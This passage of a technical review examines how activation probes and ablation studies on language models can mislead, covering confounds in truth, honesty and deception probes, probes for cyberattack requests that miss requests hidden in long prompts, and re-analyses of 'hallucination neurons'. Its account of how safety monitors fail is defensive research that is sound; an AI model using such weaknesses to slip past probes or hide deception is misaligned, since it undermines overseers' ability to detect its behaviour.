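The new probe is an ordinary linear classifier, and its main novelty is its training data. Two thirds of the data are true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, half of them negated. The rest are questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told in the system prompt to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers, with "Yes" labeled as true, even though the model assigns "No" a probability above 99%.

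Compliance and truth still agree in most of this training set, since a request to "state a fact" calls for a true statement. But a probe that followed compliance would get about a third of the examples wrong, so fitting pushes the probe toward a different signal. Without the forced wrong answers, training on nearly the same data gave a compliance score of 0.105. Adding them raised the score to 1.000, even when von Klinski and colleagues left out the chemical symbols and kept the original two topics.

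The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are not surprising, because the training data was designed to break those two correlations. The persona results are stronger evidence, since the training data contained no characters with beliefs of their own.

Breaking the correlation can also show that a probe captures little of the property it was meant to measure. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* tests correctness probes on a reversed set of right answers that the model rejects when asked about them and wrong answers that it endorses. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors. The simplest probe direction was the average activation on right answers minus the average on wrong ones. When fitted on one subject and tested on the other, it ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones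 in all eight comparisons.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* then separates the two properties. It computes the correctness direction by subtracting wrong from right among the answers the model endorsed, doing the same among those it rejected, and averaging the two differences. A four-cell design allows the same stratification for familiarity. The direction for the model's own judgement carried over to the other subject in every model, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 every time. So these probes transferred between subjects largely because they tracked the model's judgement of its answers. The test covers an unusual group of questions, which the model answered both rightly and wrongly in eight attempts and then judged with confidence.

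### Holding out words, constructions and wording

Researchers can build a reversed test set only for a confound they already suspect. Holding out whole categories of input, as Yu and colleagues did with types of story, can catch a shortcut that nobody has identified. If "betrayed" appears in both the training and test sentences, a probe for immoral acts can succeed by detecting the word. Test sentences with new words prevent that, but a probe can still succeed if those words are similar to the training words, as Leung's did with unseen adjectives. It is therefore better to hold out whole constructions as well.

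Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, wrote 200 pairs of sentences in four constructions. In one, the motive decides whether an act is moral, as in lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. In another, the recipient does, as in giving the last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. A probe on OLMo-2 1B, trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that used only which words occurred.

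The probe uses more than which words appear, but it might still respond to whether they are pleasant. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all on the moral side, and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are on the other. The word-count baseline can't rule this out. More pairs like the hungry and wealthy strangers would test it, because in those pairs the pleasant word belongs to the less moral act.

Paraphrases test whether a probe depends on exact wording, and the results vary widely. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty direction" with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were reworded using synonyms, a new sentence structure, or translation into another language and back. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used a much easier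 test, which only put phrases such as "To be precise" in front of answers to new questions. Its correctness probe still scored 0.926.

A paraphrase can also be less familiar to the model than the original. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, translated them, and reordered their words to sound like Yoda. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a poor score couldn't come from testing a probe on a type of wording missing from its training data. In all four model families, the probes still separated true statements from false ones less well as perplexity rose.

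A researcher whose probe fails on paraphrases should therefore give the paraphrases new behavioural labels and train a second probe on them. If the second probe succeeds, the original probe depended on the wording. If it also fails, the model's activations may no longer separate the two groups.

### How many kinds of example a probe needs

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how well probes carry over between kinds of conversation. Each probe used Gemma-3-27B's activations to detect one of three concepts: whether a situation was high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, or whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. For example, a reply could fail to follow an instruction by refusing a harmless request or by relying on an earlier document after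 the user had supplied a new one.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on other kinds, generated examples | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, real examples | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Examples needed for half the possible gain (median) | 22 | 22 | 164 |

When all the training examples were of the same kind as the test examples, 7 to 11 generated examples were enough for half the gain, whichever concept the probe detected. The instruction probes needed more data mainly because examples of one kind helped little with the others. The same may well be true of competence probes. For instance, the probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia did little better than guessing on maths word problems.

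Someone building a probe can list the kinds of input it has to cover, train a probe on each kind separately, and test it on the others. If the scores are low, the training set needs enough examples of every kind. High scores are harder to interpret, because a probe that relies on a confound present in every kind will also score high.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), probes on Gemma 3 models separated answers given under honest and deceptive instructions with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The probe on the 27B model fell to chance when the model answered in styles such as slang or pirate talk. Adding four styles to the probes' training data raised the average AUROC on four other styles to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model.

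But between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers in the original data were correct, because the model had failed to lie. In the plain-style test, the 4B probe separated honest answers from these failed lies (0.999) as well as it separated them from real lies (0.998), so it was evidently detecting the instruction to lie. Training on more styles can't fix this, because the instruction matches the label in every style. The training data would also need true answers that were given after instructions to lie and labelled as true, much like the forced wrong answers in von Klinski's design.

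### Short training inputs and long test inputs

Probes can also fail when only the length of the input changes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short. Some test prompts contained such a request hidden among whole code repositories, and similar harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

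| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the scores of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Learns which tokens to weight | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Same, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Takes the highest average over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because the other tokens outweigh the request. Suppose a request takes up 100 tokens that score +5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is +2 in a 200-token prompt but about −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest-scoring window instead preserves the request's high score, but it also gives a long prompt many more chances to produce a high score by accident. A related design that used the maximum flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

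Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The windowed probe did nearly as well without long training prompts. A competence probe that reads a single token avoids the averaging problem, but that token's activations can still change with prompt length, as they did in Qwen2.5's last layers. A probe trained on bare questions therefore also needs testing on the same questions placed after long documents.

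### Confounds nobody has thought of

Reversed sets test only the confounds that someone has thought to reverse. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder sets. On the persona data, it scored 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something other than the three tested confounds must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain. They found the failure because the persona data reverse many things at once. A broad test is worth running alongside the targeted ones, even though it can't identify the cause of a failure.

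The new probe did worst on fictional characters in all three models. On Gemma 3 27B, with both answers in character, it averaged 0.900 over all the characters but only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes such worlds so fully that the model mixes facts about them with facts about the real one. If so, familiarity may again explain the errors, and a suitable next test would compare false claims from famous and obscure novels.

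## Testing whether the selected units do the work

Even a probe that succeeds on reversed inputs may rely on units that the model doesn't use. The next step is to change those units' activations and see what happens to the output. A researcher can ablate a unit, scale it (multiply its activation by a chosen factor), or patch it (replace its activation with the one it had on another input). Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on a question about LeBron James and 0.5 on the same question about Wilson Brown. On the James question, the simplest form of ablation sets the activation to 0, scaling by two sets it to 4.0, and patching from the Brown question sets it to 0.5.

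### Selective units in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers gave an early warning that a unit can respond strongly to a class without mattering much. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (mean on preferred class − mean on other classes) / (mean on preferred class + mean on other classes)

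A unit that averages 3.0 on cats and 1.0 on everything else has a selectivity score of 0.5. Setting highly selective units to zero, one at a time, did no more damage than doing the same to other units. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, zeroing more selective units even tended to do less damage; selectivity and damage had a correlation of −0.428.

The effect of removing a unit can look negligible or large depending on whether researchers measure accuracy overall or by class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 points on youth hostels. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so researchers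 who measured only overall accuracy would miss it.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probes with ablation. They sorted the units in each layer into 16 equal groups by how selective and how active they were. A linear classifier could recognise a class from the units that responded most to it, but also from units that responded more to everything else. Removing the second set had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. Removing the units that were both highly selective and highly active usually did the most damage. In one layer of the network AlexNet, it lowered the right answer for pictures of bookcases by almost 300 places in the network's ranking.

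### What to put in place of an activation

Setting a unit to zero can put the network in a state that no input produces. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4.8 and 5.2 whatever the input. The later layers have only received values near 5 from it, so a zero is a much bigger change than any input could cause. If accuracy then falls, the network may have needed the information in the neuron, or the later layers may handle the zero poorly because they never received such a value from it in training.

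Replacing the activation with its average, 5.0 here, removes the variation and keeps the neuron in its usual range. Resampling instead uses the neuron's activation on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both methods delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. An average over trivia questions preserves the fact that the input is a trivia question, while an average over all kinds of text removes that too. The researcher therefore has to choose the reference inputs as carefully as the comparison set for a localizer.

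The average can also be an unnatural value. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 4 on the other half, its average of 2 never occurs. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the neuron's most common value instead. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero in their image networks. Those networks used a function that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so zero was probably a normal value for many units. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that does the least harm, so that any remaining damage is more likely to come from the missing information.

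*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled choice, because each replacement activation occurs naturally. But the replacements come from one input and the rest of the network's activations from another, so the combination may still be new. The paper's title refers to self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablated part, so finding no change after an ablation doesn't show that the model normally doesn't use the unit.

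Patching and scaling can also push a network's activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many methods, and mentions experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Sometimes the shift has no effect on the later layers. In other cases it turns on a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate, and the model gives the expected answer through that pathway instead of its usual one.

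Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately built such pathways. They gave four language models extra units that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then ran 1.4 million interventions, for example to make a model continue a sentence about a king with "she". By switching the planted pathways off, they could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of those pathways.

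On the pronoun task, the altered activations tended to lie closer to natural ones in false successes than in genuine successes, so two standard distance measures detected false successes with AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46. A better test held every later neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

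In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. The figure was about 30% in one set-up with Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to be genuine and then searched for another that worked. False successes therefore seem rare in ordinary patching and more common when a researcher optimises the intervention until it works.

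### Comparison units

Any network will lose some accuracy if a researcher removes enough of it. A test therefore needs other units to compare with the selected ones:

| Comparison units | Explanation they test |
|---|---|
| Random units, with the same number from each layer | Removing that many units at that depth does the damage |
| Unselected units with the same average activation | The selected units are simply more active, so zeroing them is a larger change |
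| Unselected units that correlate with the selected ones | The selected units belong to a larger group, and others in it would do as well |

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a control of the first kind, matched in number and type of component. Their measure is

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with selected units ablated) / intact accuracy

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random units and 50% without the selected ones, the necessity is (70 − 50)/80 = 0.25. One random set is not enough, because some sets include an important unit by chance. As with randomly initialised networks, a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 random sets.

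A study of picture naming shows why testing random units is useful. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added noise to LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text, and compared its naming errors with those of 278 people who had lost language abilities after a stroke. They sorted responses to 175 pictures into seven categories, such as related words, invented words and no response. They counted a noise configuration as matching a patient if at least six of the seven category counts fell within the variation people show when they retake the test.

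By default, Yang and colleagues applied the noise to randomly chosen units in one layer. As a control, they applied it to the units whose activations differed most between pictures. The selected units matched 58.3% of patients, compared with 59.4% for the random units. Elsewhere, however, the supplement gives 59.4% for all 50 random draws and 62.9% for the 20 draws used in the control, so the random units may have matched more patients than this comparison suggests.

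The two sets often had many units in common, though. When the noise covers 80% of a layer, a random set will include about 80% of the selected units, and at 100% the sets are identical. The researchers also searched 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion and noise level for each patient, so either kind of set had many chances to produce a match. Matching patients' errors therefore doesn't show whether the selected units have a special role in naming. The kind of damage seems to have mattered more. In an earlier test with 81 patients, noise matched 81% of them and setting weights to zero matched 54%.

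### Comparison tasks

Ablating selected units can do more damage than ablating random ones because the model needs the selected units for everything. Li and Subramani tested this on five models with six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they found the attention heads and MLP blocks that contributed most, then measured how much worse the model did without them. Ablating a task's own components lowered accuracy more than ablating the components selected for other tasks, but only by 0.7 points with one selection method and 5.4 points with the other. Ablating most of these components did more damage than the random control, so a researcher who tested only one task would have concluded that they were specific to that task.

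Individual neurons were more task-specific. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task much more than removing another task's neurons. But the neurons important for at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of those important for any one example, so they described poorly how the model does the task as a whole. These conclusions held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

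For a claim about factual recall, useful comparison tasks include arithmetic, grammar, and copying a fact that the prompt supplies. The copying task uses the same answer format but doesn't require the model to remember anything. If performance drops as much on copying as on recall, the units probably help the model produce answers in general. The researcher should also read some of the output to check that the model can still write sentences.

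### Hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues provide a good case to work through, because other researchers have re-examined their neurons. They asked six models trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions with ten right answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones, leaving out refusals. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the words in each response that contained the answer. For every neuron, they then computed its contribution to its layer's output at each token:

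contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the layer's whole MLP output

If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.3 to an output of length 10, its contribution is 0.03. A linear classifier with a penalty on its weights was then trained to separate the answer words of wrong responses from those of right responses and from all other words. The "H-neurons" are those with positive weights, which contribute more when the answer is wrong. They made up 0.01 to 0.35 per thousand neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons in its MLPs, 0.10 per thousand were H-neurons, or about 35.

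Gao and colleagues claim that these neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four behaviours: answering questions with false premises, adopting false statements from the prompt, abandoning a right answer when the user doubts it, and following harmful instructions. All four generally became more common as the factor rose, though not always steadily. Gemma 3 4B, for example, gave in to doubting users more often at first and then less often. The researchers suggest that strong scaling may push a model's activations outside their normal range.

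The H-neurons paper compares H-neurons with random neurons as predictors of errors, but it reports no such comparison for scaling the neurons. Some of the scaling results could come from general damage, since a damaged model will also miss false premises and abandon correct answers. Damage is a less convincing explanation for the increase in harmful answers, or for the drop in compliance when the neurons were suppressed. Scaling random neurons by the same factors would show how much of the pattern is specific to the H-neurons.

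The selection method also limits what an ablation can show. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength partly to keep trivia accuracy high when they suppressed the selected neurons, so high accuracy after suppression isn't independent evidence that H-neurons are separate from the model's knowledge.

### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma. Their trivia, biomedical and web-search questions came from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They then applied five diagnostics:

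- They checked whether each selected neuron had a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with a neuron outside the selected set.
- They repeated the selection on resampled training data and measured how much the sets overlapped.
- They refitted the classifier with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, and checked whether the same neurons came out on top.
- They scaled the selected neurons and compared the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers.
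- They compared the neurons selected on different question sets and in different models.

The results for Gemma 3 4B were:

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| AUROC for predicting errors | 0.811 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| Neurons with a strongly correlated partner | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Overlap between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Also top-ranked under the other penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

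The TriviaQA diagnostics come from a second run that selected ten neurons. In total, 19 of the 22 neurons had a strongly correlated partner. Overlap is again the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of ten with an overlap of 0.47 share six or seven neurons.

The two penalties explain much of this instability. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on it. The penalty used to select H-neurons is the sum of the absolute weights. It equals 1 whether one neuron has all the weight or each has half, so tiny differences in the data determine which neuron is selected. The other penalty is the sum of the squared weights. It equals 1 if one neuron has all the weight but 0.5 if each has half, so the classifier keeps both.

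The neurons selected for TriviaQA and BioASQ had four in common, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Yet a classifier trained on NQ-Open predicted errors on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809. The signal that predicts errors is therefore spread over many neurons, and each search finds a few of them.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested more varied tasks, including legal questions, judging the sentiment of financial news, and finding security flaws in code. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. When they changed only the random seed, the selected sets of neurons had an average overlap of 0.467. They interpret this as a sign of real signal, while Cavus and colleagues treat any overlap below 0.7 as a warning. Both can be right, because a real signal can come from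 interchangeable neurons.

The pattern of transfer also fits neurons that respond to familiarity, but neurons involved in factual recall would transfer in the same way. Trivia, biomedical and search questions all depend on recalling facts, and rare facts are harder to recall. A model's mistakes about the tone of a news sentence should depend much less on how often it has seen the names in that sentence.

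### The random baseline

For the intervention, Cavus and colleagues used 500 held-out questions per condition and repeated the test with five random seeds. The model's accuracy was:

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| "Random baseline" | 0.482 | 0.504 |

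The 0.482 in the last row is evidently Gemma's accuracy after an intervention on random neurons from the same layers, although the row's name could suggest the accuracy of guessing. The method includes this intervention, and the table's caption refers to it. The paper does not state whether the researchers zeroed or doubled the random neurons.

Zeroing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's score by 2.4 points, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The difference attributable to the selection is 1.0 point, or five questions out of 500. Doubling the selected neurons' activations lowered the score by only 0.6 points, less than doubling those of random neurons did.

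The p-value for Gemma, below 0.001, comes from McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. Cavus and colleagues applied it to the model with and without suppression, so it shows that zeroing nine neurons changed the answers. They did not test suppressing the selected neurons against suppressing the random ones, so the p-value doesn't show whether those two interventions differ in effect. If the two gave different outcomes on 5% of the questions, the difference between them in a single run would have a standard error of √(0.05/500), which is also 1.0 point.

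In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while changing random neurons had twice the effect, raising accuracy by 1.8 points. These figures only weakly support Cavus and colleagues' conclusion that the selected neurons have an effect beyond random baselines.

The direction of the effect is also odd, because removing neurons that cause false answers should not make a model less accurate. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have lost points by becoming more cautious. The drop could also come from their keeping every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that were more active on right answers, whereas Gao and colleagues scaled only those with positive weights. Or the neurons may help with many tasks. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other abilities after the intervention and can't rule out general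 damage.

### Separating errors from rare facts

None of the five diagnostics accounts for familiarity, although the questions that the models always got wrong probably concern rarer facts. Neurons that respond to rare names would predict errors on all three question sets. Many of these neurons would be correlated, so the search would select a different few each time. Suppressing them could also change the answers, because recognition signals affect whether a model answers.

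If H-neurons respond to novelty, they are probably not the signal that makes a model decline to answer. In the scaling experiments, strengthening H-neurons made models more compliant, whereas Ferrando and colleagues made a Gemma model refuse more questions by strengthening its "unknown" signal.

A direct test would use a model with public training text, such as OLMo 2. Researchers would sample ten answers per question, record refusals separately, and count how often the subject and the right answer occur together in the training text. They would then select neurons twice, once with the usual contrast and once with pairs of right and wrong answers matched on that count. If the neurons selected with the usual contrast respond mainly to familiarity, selection with the matched pairs should find few or none of them.

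Patching can then separate the two properties, because the researcher can choose which question the replacement values come from. *The Hydra Effect* notes that resampling allows this kind of control. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test of the usual neurons | If they respond to familiarity | If they help cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting errors among equally familiar questions | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC above 0.5 |
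| Predicting errors when the wrong answers concern the more familiar facts | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC above 0.5 |
| Patching values from a wrongly answered question into an equally familiar one that the model gets right | Little change | More wrong answers |
| Patching values from an unfamiliar question into a familiar one, when the model gets both right | Possibly more refusals | Little change |

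Patched values also carry information about the question they came from, which could by itself disturb the answer. Each test therefore needs controls that patch random, activation-matched and correlated neurons from the same source, as well as arithmetic and grammar tests to check for general damage. It also needs more questions than the earlier study used. If two interventions give different outcomes on 5% of questions, detecting a one-percentage-point difference between them four times out of five requires about 3,900 questions.
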